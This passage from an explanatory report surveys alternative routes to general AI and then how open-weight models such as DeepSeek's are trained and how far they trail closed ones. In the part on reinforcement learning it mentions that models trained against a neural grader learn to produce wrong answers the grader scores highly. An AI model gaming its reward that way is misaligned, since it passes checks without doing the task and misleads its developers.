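An outline of the design from MIT CSAIL gives five steps by which the agent builds its own abstractions. For example, a household robot first creates a new feature, a signal computed from its observations, which happens to be active when its hand is on a door handle. It then sets itself the subproblem of making that signal active. By trial and error, it learns a behaviour, called an option, that solves the subproblem. Next it learns a model of the result, such as where the robot ends up. Finally, it plans with that model, treating "get to the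 handle" as one move instead of hundreds of small ones. The robot can repeat the process with more complex features, such as being in the next room. It chooses these subproblems itself, whereas V-JEPA 2 relied on people to choose its intermediate goals.

Learning from experience requires a network that can learn continually, which today's networks do badly. Updating a whole model on one new example damages what it already knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable". One of his two proposed remedies is to give every weight its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves after an error, and to have the system learn the step sizes too. Most weights would then barely move on a new example.

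The other remedy is continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which gradually become less varied. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and the usual training procedure determines which are useful.

Sutton has not yet combined the remedies but hopes to within a couple of years, and the later steps of OaK are further off. V-JEPA 2 learns a model and then plans with it, although Sutton says in the podcast that no system in the field does this. His co-founder Khurram Javed makes the narrower claim that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered itself. If Javed is right, nobody, including Sutton, has yet demonstrated the central idea of OaK.

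Sutton and Javed have set up Oak Lab to build such an agent, and BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that they hope it will one day run on 20 watts. They envision a trillion-parameter model, although Javed concedes that just storing the parameters would probably take more than 20 watts with current memory chips. A more useful early test than power use would be whether an agent can spend months in one job and end up better at it than a language model with good notes, without forgetting what it could do at the start.

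### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver is making a more extreme bet than Sutton. He left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining. Javed, by contrast, does not object to any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

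The precedent for Silver's plan is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But AlphaZero had exact rules and a clear result at the end of every game. An agent that has to learn programming or biology from nothing may go a very long time before its first reward. Pretraining gives a language model sensible first guesses that reinforcement learning can then improve, and even AlphaProof had human proofs to start from.

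Ineffable has so far announced funding, staff and computing power. In June, PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026) reported a computing agreement. In a company blog post, Silver called the project his life's work and promised to give away whatever he earns from it, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026).

*Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took on six more co-founders in September. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Kahn infers that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research. The company does not seem to have published any research results, so the case for it rests on Silver's earlier successes in games and mathematics. Ineffable would have to show that an agent can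 become good at an open-ended subject without human examples, and at an affordable cost.

### Are language models absorbing these ideas?

Supporters of language models can reply that developers already use the best of these ideas. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training, and coding agents run their programs and observe what happens. Silver and Sutton cite such systems as signs that the change has begun. Their paper's definition of learning from experience includes adapting to feedback within a system's context, with no change to its weights. GPT-6 Astra did this when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Sutton later insisted that the weights must change, which is a stricter requirement than the paper's definition.

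In the Sequoia podcast, the host Sonya Huang gives a version of this reply to Sutton and Javed. She says that developers can create any number of simulated worlds and that some self-driving car companies have trained their systems mainly in simulation. Sutton answers that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator, which will leave out things such as the wear in a robot's motors or what other people are thinking. Javed adds that engineers have to build each simulation, find its errors and fix them. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, they would first have to work out how to simulate the echoes. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

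This answer works well for robots and for dealing with people, but it is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where the practice environment can be nearly identical to the real one. A proof that passes the checker in training, for example, is a real proof. Human engineers also need not remain the bottleneck, because AI systems already write most of the research code at the leading companies and could presumably build and repair many of the simulators too.

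Language-model developers have made less progress with continual learning. Huang's co-host Alfred Lin points out that some models' weights do change in use, and the speakers discuss the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model from customers' data. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it very inefficient. As he understands it, Cursor pools data from thousands of users or more for each update, because updating on one person's data would cause forgetting. The model therefore can't learn what a particular customer wants to teach it.

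Javed doubts that the big laboratories will solve this. He thinks developers can't add the new algorithms to an existing model and would have to train one from scratch. The first results would be worse than those of current models, and companies tied to a product won't accept that. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before founding his own company, has likewise said such fundamental research is no longer possible at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

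They may be right about who will make the discovery. But the big laboratories spend heavily on experiments, and can test a method that performs poorly at first without selling the result. They also train new models regularly, so if Oak Lab published a method that worked, having to start from scratch would do little to stop them from copying it.

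## Program search, cognitive architectures and brain-based designs

LeCun, Sutton and Silver all keep a neural network at the centre of their designs. François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, wants AI to learn by writing short programs instead. Ben Goertzel, who used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" as a book title, wants logic, evolution and neural networks to share one memory. Other researchers start from the brain and either borrow its design or try to copy it neuron by neuron.

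### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's preference for programs follows from how he defines intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

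A fair comparison also has to allow for how much the test differs from the practice. Chollet calls this generalisation difficulty:

GD = H(S|T) / H(S)

T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. If T passes the test unchanged, the generalisation difficulty is zero. If a driving system practises only on empty roads, the shortest program for those roads has no code for pedestrians, so a test in a busy city would have a high generalisation difficulty. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly in general, so the formula can guide test design but can't produce a score.

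Chollet's ARC puzzles are such a test. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that Chollet thinks people are born with.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim his definition is the only valid one. An AI that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person would do badly on his measure but could still do most intellectual work.

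### Searching for a program

In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that reproduces every example. It builds candidates from a domain-specific language, a fixed list of small operations such as "rotate the grid". Knoop and Chollet (2024) explain in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that the method is attractive because it can work from two or three examples and a correct program is exact. A program for addition, for instance, works on any numbers, even ones far larger than those in the examples.

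Program search is difficult because the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With 74 operations, there are about 5,500 two-step programs and 2.2 billion five-step ones. Brute-force search still won the first ARC contest in 2020, with a score of 19%. To improve on this, Knoop and Chollet want to use a neural network to predict which programs are worth trying, much as a chess player uses intuition to choose a few moves to calculate. According to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, even a basic early form of this guidance made the search about ten times faster.

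*Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (Ouellette, 2024) describes GridCoder, a system with a list of 74 operations and a 452-million-parameter network that Ouellette trained on artificial puzzles. The paper gives the example of an ARC puzzle whose answer is four copies of the input grid side by side, with the first and third flipped left to right. A row that reads 1 2 3 becomes 3 2 1 1 2 3 3 2 1 1 2 3.

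The network looks at an input grid and its output, then gives a probability for each operation at each position in the program. Here it is at least 99% sure of each step that joins the copies in a row, but much less sure what to do to each copy first:

| Copy | Leave alone | Flip left to right | Turn upside down (180°) | Flip top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 17% | 11% | 10% |
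| Second | 43% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Third | 24% | 33% | 20% | 16% |
| Fourth | 31% | 26% | 19% | 14% |

Quarter turns get 5% or less each. GridCoder multiplies the probabilities to rank whole programs. The top-ranked program flips only the third copy, with a probability of 0.56 × 0.43 × 0.33 × 0.31, or about 2.5%, and is wrong. The correct program has a probability of about 0.7% and ranks behind roughly twenty others. But GridCoder can run each program on the example grids and discard those that give the wrong output, so it soon reaches the correct one. Without the probabilities, it might have to try all 1,296 combinations, even if the search were limited to four copies in a row.

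GridCoder's operations could express a solution to only 29 of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set. Its network solved 4 of those 29 alone and 23 with search. No version solved more than 1% of the hidden test puzzles.

Search helped when the network was unsure, but not when it was confidently wrong. The training puzzles never included a grid repeated five times in a row, so the network gave that structure almost no probability and the search never reached it. In a further trial, GridCoder solved one of ten puzzles with unfamiliar structures. Ouellette then simulated a version that could start a new search from a partial program's output, and it solved eight.

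A person also had to write the list of operations. DreamCoder, an influential system from 2021, extends its own list. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the quantity that DreamCoder tries to minimise:

total length = L(library) + Σ L(programᵢ | library)

The library is the list of operations, and the second term is the total length of all the programs written with it. After solving a batch of tasks, DreamCoder looks for fragments that recur in the solutions. If fifty programs flip a grid and then join it to the original, storing those two steps as one operation lengthens the library slightly but shortens all fifty programs. Later solutions also become easier to find because they need fewer steps. This is a small feedback loop, although each new operation helps only with tasks that resemble the old ones.

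### Have language models absorbed program search?

Language models can now generate the candidate programs. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on ARC by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and checking them against the examples. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. More careful search solves more tasks with fewer programs. On one set of tasks in *Narcissus* (2026), programs written by a language model solved about 15%, and a search guided by those programs solved roughly three times as many, because even the wrong programs contained useful fragments.

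However, language models have also done well on ARC without a separate search program. In 2024, Chollet said that they could not adapt to the slightest novelty and that scaling the current approach alone would not fix this. Reasoning models have since solved nearly all of the original puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with his claim.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suggest in *ARC Prize 2025* that a model's written reasoning can count as a program in ordinary language, which the model refines by trial and error. This view has some merit, but if any chain of reasoning is a program, language models already do program synthesis, and the case for treating it as a separate route to general intelligence is much weaker.

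Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether an explicit program still helps. He gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. One version only had to describe the rules of each game in words. The most demanding version had to write a working simulation of each game, simplify it regularly and check that it reproduced every past observation. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the most demanding version always scored highest, sometimes narrowly. But with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version that only had to describe the rules finished every level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

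So an explicit, tested program seems to help most when the model is weaker or thinks for less time. The experiment can't show that programs are unnecessary, because every version could write throwaway scripts. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released after they were.

The evidence for Chollet's claim about efficiency is stronger. CompressARC, a prize-winning entry in the 2025 contest, has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains from scratch on each puzzle and solves 20% of the original evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics chip. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, as Chollet recommends, but uses ordinary neural network training rather than a search over programs. Its success therefore supports his preference for short descriptions more than his preference for program search.

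The main doubt is whether ARC puzzles resemble real-world problems. Each puzzle was designed around a rule, so a fairly short program can solve it. Nobody knows whether a short program exists for recognising sarcasm or judging a business plan. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that AI needs to build explicit models such as equations, causal graphs and programs. But the paper acknowledges that a short program can fit the observations for the wrong reasons, so each program needs an independent test.

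### What Ndea has published

Chollet left Google and founded Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, to combine program synthesis with deep learning. Y Combinator's company profile of Ndea lists 15 people and the aim of building "a factory for rapid scientific advancement".

The company's central idea seems to be "symbolic descent", which would look for the simplest set of symbols that explains the data, rather than adjust a network's weights. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of a 2026 interview, reports that Chollet put the chance of success at around 10–15%. He also suggested that AGI might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge.

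Ndea has said little about how symbolic descent would work. On its podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, researchers discuss program synthesis. One guest, Céline Hocquette, who works at Ndea, discussed a way of splitting a program into parts so that a computer can learn it from few examples. But Ndea seems to have published no paper, model or benchmark score under its own name, so the evidence for its approach comes from other people's systems.

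### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel doubts that any single method will be enough. His OpenCog Hyperon is an open-source cognitive architecture, a design for how the parts of a mind fit together. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes its shared memory, the Atomspace, as a metagraph, a network in which links can connect other links as well as nodes. For example, Hyperon could store "Anna believes that Ben owns the car" by linking Anna to the link between Ben and the car.

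The Atomspace also holds programs written in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, each stored as a part of the network that can rewrite other parts. For example, if the network records that Rex is a dog and that dogs are animals, a MeTTa program could find the matching pattern and add a link recording that Rex is an animal. Another program could rewrite that program in the same way, so the system can modify its own methods as well as its facts.

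Goertzel's main claim is that different methods help one another when they share this memory, an effect he calls cognitive synergy. For example, when a logic program has thousands of possible next steps in a proof, a neural network could suggest the promising ones. An evolutionary program, which makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the best, could propose new rules, and the logic program could reject any that contradict known facts. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) also includes language models in the design. Hyperon could query them with the same kind of pattern it uses to query its own memory, and logical reasoning could guide their retraining.

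This flexibility may require more computing. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) explained that an earlier OpenCog did not express everything in one uniform language because that would have been less efficient to run and less convenient for developers, though it would help a system that programs itself. Hyperon moves toward a uniform language by building its reasoning methods from the same nodes and links as its facts.

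Goertzel also wants AGI to have no single owner. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes an Atomspace spread across many machines and, in some deployments, decentralised. Hyperon is meant to run on SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network that Goertzel co-founded, where developers can offer AI services without a central company. But methods that constantly read and change the same memory need fast connections, and links between volunteers' computers are far slower than those inside a data centre.

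Critics usually say that Hyperon has few demonstrations for such an ambitious design, especially one with two predecessors, OpenCog and the Novamente Cognition Engine. Cognitive synergy should be easy enough to test. The whole system should beat its best component on a hard benchmark, and removing one of the other components should make it worse. A language that can rewrite itself is weaker evidence, because Python programs can rewrite Python too, and the hard part is knowing which changes are improvements. Rodionov, who works at SingularityNET, built his ARC-AGI-3 agent on OpenAI's Codex, which is also telling, although one researcher's choice doesn't prove much.

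### The Thousand Brains Project

The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, consists largely of similar small units called cortical columns. The Thousand Brains Project aims to build AI from copies of such a unit. According to *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), each copy, called a learning module, models objects by combining what its sensor detects with how the sensor moves. The modules then share their results through a common protocol.

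Someone touching a mug in the dark with several fingers may feel a handle with one and a rim with another. Either part alone could belong to many objects. If each finger has its own module and the modules compare their lists of possible objects, the mug may be the only object on every list.

The project's first open-source system, Monty, stores each object as features at particular locations. When its sensor moves to a new point on the mug, Monty changes only that point in its model of the mug, instead of adjusting weights throughout a network. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty needs far less computation to learn than deep learning does, and compares well with it at recognising objects. Local changes should also protect what Monty has learned about other objects, and Sutton hopes to give ordinary networks the same protection.

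So far, this evidence concerns object perception. According to the project's 2024 paper, learning modules should work "at any level of abstraction", but it isn't obvious what would correspond to a location in a legal argument. The paper describes Monty as a simple first-generation system. The 2025 study left out learning without labels, although this is supposed to be central to the design.

### Copying a whole brain

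Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain in enough detail for the copy to behave like the original. Its main attraction is that the brain is already a general intelligence, so a sufficiently accurate copy should work even if nobody understood why.

The procedure has four steps. Researchers first scan a preserved brain by cutting it into very thin slices and photographing each with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, where neurons connect, while people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Next, the researchers model the brain with equations that describe how each neuron and synapse behaves. Finally, they connect the model to a real or simulated body and run it on a computer.

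Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302-neuron nervous system in 1986. In 2024, a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025, another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about half a billion synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

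Even a perfect connectome would show which neurons connect but not exactly how strongly one affects another, like a circuit diagram with no values for the components. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) explains that molecular details determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Recordings from a living brain could supply some of the missing numbers, but brain scanners such as fMRI can't pick out single neurons. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for forty years, but it has not been enough to build an emulation that convincingly reproduces everything the worm does.

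Computing power may be a smaller obstacle. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so updating each one a thousand times a second, at one operation per update, would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second. A large AI data centre can do far more than that. If the model had to include the chemistry inside each synapse, though, the requirement could grow by many orders of magnitude.

### How the four routes compare

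| Route | Computing power | Best evidence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program search with a neural guide | One graphics chip for small systems, but the search grows explosively with program length | GridCoder solved 23 of the 29 puzzles that its operations could express, and at most 1% of hidden ones | The 2025 ARC Prize winners are open source; Ndea does not seem to have released a system |
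| OpenCog Hyperon | Unclear; the design can spread over many machines | A detailed design and working software, with few demonstrations | Open source |
| Thousand Brains | Very little for learning objects | Efficient object recognition, but nothing close to general intellectual work | Open source |
| Whole brain emulation | At least 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human brain, perhaps vastly more | A fruit fly's connectome, but no convincing emulation even of a worm | Major connectomes are public, but making them takes specialised microscopes |

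The low computing figures for program search and Monty come from small, tidy tasks, and language models also seemed to need little computing when they could do very little. Program search has the best evidence of the four, but much of it now comes from systems that include a language model. Whole brain emulation depends least on a new theory of intelligence, but it needs measurements that nobody can yet make across a whole human brain.

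## Open models: how they are made and how far they trail

OpenCog Hyperon and Monty are open source, but the most capable AI systems that anyone can download are ordinary large language models. Most of these models come from Chinese companies, which have far fewer chips than their closed rivals in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two of these companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Even so, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

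One reason is that methods spread. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and others can see from a successful product that an idea works. After OpenAI released o1, several other laboratories built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computation. But closed companies read the open papers too. Developers who copy a method also have to work out which details matter and wait for a training run to finish, and the leader moves on in the meantime. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Open developers also need to get more out of each chip. The best-documented examples of this come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights and unusually detailed papers.

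### Sparse networks

An ordinary "dense" network uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

The network chooses experts by giving each one a score:

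sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

Here u is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network, eᵢ is a list that the network has learned for expert i, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The experts with the highest scores process the token, and the output is:

h = u + Σ Sⱼ(u) + Σ gᵢFᵢ(u)

The Sⱼ are a few shared experts that process every token, and the Fᵢ are the experts the network chooses for a given token. The weight gᵢ is a chosen expert's score divided by the sum of all the chosen experts' scores. If the network chose two experts with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their weights would be 75% and 25%.

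If a few experts get most of the tokens, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek's training program therefore adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the network picks, but not how much each chosen expert's output counts.

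Only active parameters count towards computation, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many. Sparsity doesn't save memory, though, because the chips still have to hold every expert.

The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers one successful run and excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. At MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI, experiments use much more computing than final training.

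Still, DeepSeek's run used relatively little compute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million chip-hours for Apertus-70B, a dense Swiss model that was trained on a similar amount of text and has about a tenth as many parameters as DeepSeek's model. Sparsity doesn't explain the whole difference, since DeepSeek also saved time with low-precision arithmetic.

DeepSeek has since reduced the memory and computation needed to process long texts. A language model keeps a record of earlier tokens, and this record can fill a chip's memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to compress it. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro's record takes up a tenth of the memory that V3.2's did. V4-Pro also needs only 27% as much computation for each new token, although it is a larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active.

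### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

DeepSeek made reinforcement learning cheaper too. A common older method trains a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do, so that the training procedure can tell whether an attempt went better than expected. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no second network. The model attempts each question 16 times, and the program compares the attempts with one another:

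Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result, Aᵢ, determines how much more or less likely the training makes that kind of attempt. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the model gets every attempt right, or every attempt wrong, it learns nothing from that question.

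DeepSeek first applied this to the pretrained V3 model, without showing it any worked solutions. Simple programs checked the model's answers to mathematics problems and ran the code it wrote. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to grade these tasks, because a model in training tends to learn to produce wrong answers that such a network scores highly. On a 2024 American mathematics contest, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

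The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek started training with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, though this reward slightly reduced accuracy.

This stage of training can be cheap if a company already has a good base model. MiniMax trained its M1 model this way on 512 chips over three weeks for about $530,000.

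### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on them, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). This kind of training minimises:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer, and P is the probability that the student gives to that token. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but the text now comes from a stronger model.

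Distillation worked much better than having the small model learn by trial and error. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's comparison of two models with 32 billion parameters on the 2024 contest. The distilled one scored 72.6%, and the one DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. But Epoch AI points out that the benefit shrinks with the student:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics contest | Graduate-level science questions |
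|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

For V4, DeepSeek used distillation to combine skills. It trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single student on all of them with this loss:

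L = Σ wᵢ D(P ‖ Qᵢ), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) is the probability the student gives to v as the next token, Qᵢ(v) is the probability that specialist i gives it, and wᵢ is the importance of that specialist. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. A student that gives them 50% each has a divergence of 0.51, and one that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.04.

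The student model generates the answers itself, and the specialist models supply their probabilities for each token it might have chosen. This training corrects the student's own mistakes, whereas a student trained only to copy good answers may never get examples of how to recover from a bad step.

### The dispute over copying closed models

DeepSeek could calculate that second loss because it owned the specialists and could read their probabilities for every token. A customer of a closed model usually gets only text, so anyone who wants to copy the model has to train on its answers. Epoch AI notes that this isn't strictly distillation, but most people call it that.

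Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of training on Claude's answers in this way. If the accusation is right, these competitors got part of the benefit of Anthropic's years of research while paying only for queries. Defenders of the practice can reply that closed companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

Distillation may explain part of the open models' performance, but it can't explain all of it. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computation a developer needs by several times, but probably not by ten times. To reason well in many settings, a model also needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, and DeepSeek has published a working method for this.

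A student model can also learn only from the outputs its teacher provides. In a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat other open-weight models at offensive hacking but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if US models refuse to write attacks for ordinary customers, because a student would then have no examples to copy.

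### OLMo, a fully open model

DeepSeek explains its methods in its papers but doesn't publish the tens of trillions of tokens it trains on, so nobody else can rebuild its models. The Allen Institute for AI released *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) with the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions of the model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) extends this to every stage of post-training.

Access to a model's training data matters for research. During R1-Zero's training, the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often and to reconsider its steps, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". Outsiders can't search DeepSeek's pretraining text to find out whether reinforcement learning created this habit or just strengthened something already there. Olmo 3 includes models trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, as R1-Zero was, so researchers can look for the same behaviour in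 those models and search their training data.

The institute's largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its developers describe it as the strongest fully open reasoning model at its release, which is a much easier standard to meet than being the strongest open-weight model. Olmo 3's training used distillation too, so even a fully open model may owe some of its ability to a less open teacher.

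### How far open models trail

The lag is usually measured as the time since the best closed model was only as good as today's best open one. Epoch AI calculated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 20 April, for example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5 and came out in November 2025, so on the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

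Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, which gave an average lag of four months. The lag would be six months if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. The four-month figure is generous to open models because it treats two models as equal when the difference between them is unclear. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

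An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months may not mean much, since the newer figure covers only five months and a single strong release could change it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a Claude model released five months before it.

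The institute also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model that was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, although the institute has fewer long tests and treats them as weaker evidence.

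In 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking ability seemed to be closing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3, the top open model on its index of hacking ability, was six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but there is little sign of open models overtaking closed ones.

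### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and developers of open models seem to do this more than developers of closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions nobody can practise on. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that a popular index overstates the abilities of open models. He expects them to stay close to closed models in coding, where public code is plentiful and programs can check the results.

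Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. If so, the practical gap between open and closed models in coding has narrowed, whatever the indexes show.

Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased ones. Closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, and can use them for their own research in the meantime. Open developers usually have less reason to hold back a finished model, because they build models to publish them. Open models therefore probably trail closed companies' internal models by more than any publicly measured lag.

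A lag in months describes how quickly open models have caught up in the past. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but not the large jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warns that its result can't predict when an open model will match that jump. If progress sped up, the same lag in months would also mean a bigger difference in ability.

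AISI's results may, however, slightly understate how good the open models are, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them.

### Who publishes what

By late 2026, several Chinese companies were publishing the weights of their best models, while the large US companies kept theirs closed and released smaller or older ones:

| Developer | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, R1, V4-Pro | No major model |
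| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 | No major model |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | No major model |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-Max, Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 4 | Gemini |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 and its successors |
| Meta | Llama | Muse Spark |
| Anthropic | None | Claude |

Companies sometimes change their policies on releasing weights. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In April 2026, Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, without the weights, though it said it would eventually offer open versions of its new models. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. The Chinese search company Baidu moved towards open ones, and cited DeepSeek's success when it published its ERNIE 4.5 model. How far open models trail therefore depends partly on the business decisions of a few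 companies. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all stopped publishing weights, open models could fall further behind quickly.

### Arguments for open release

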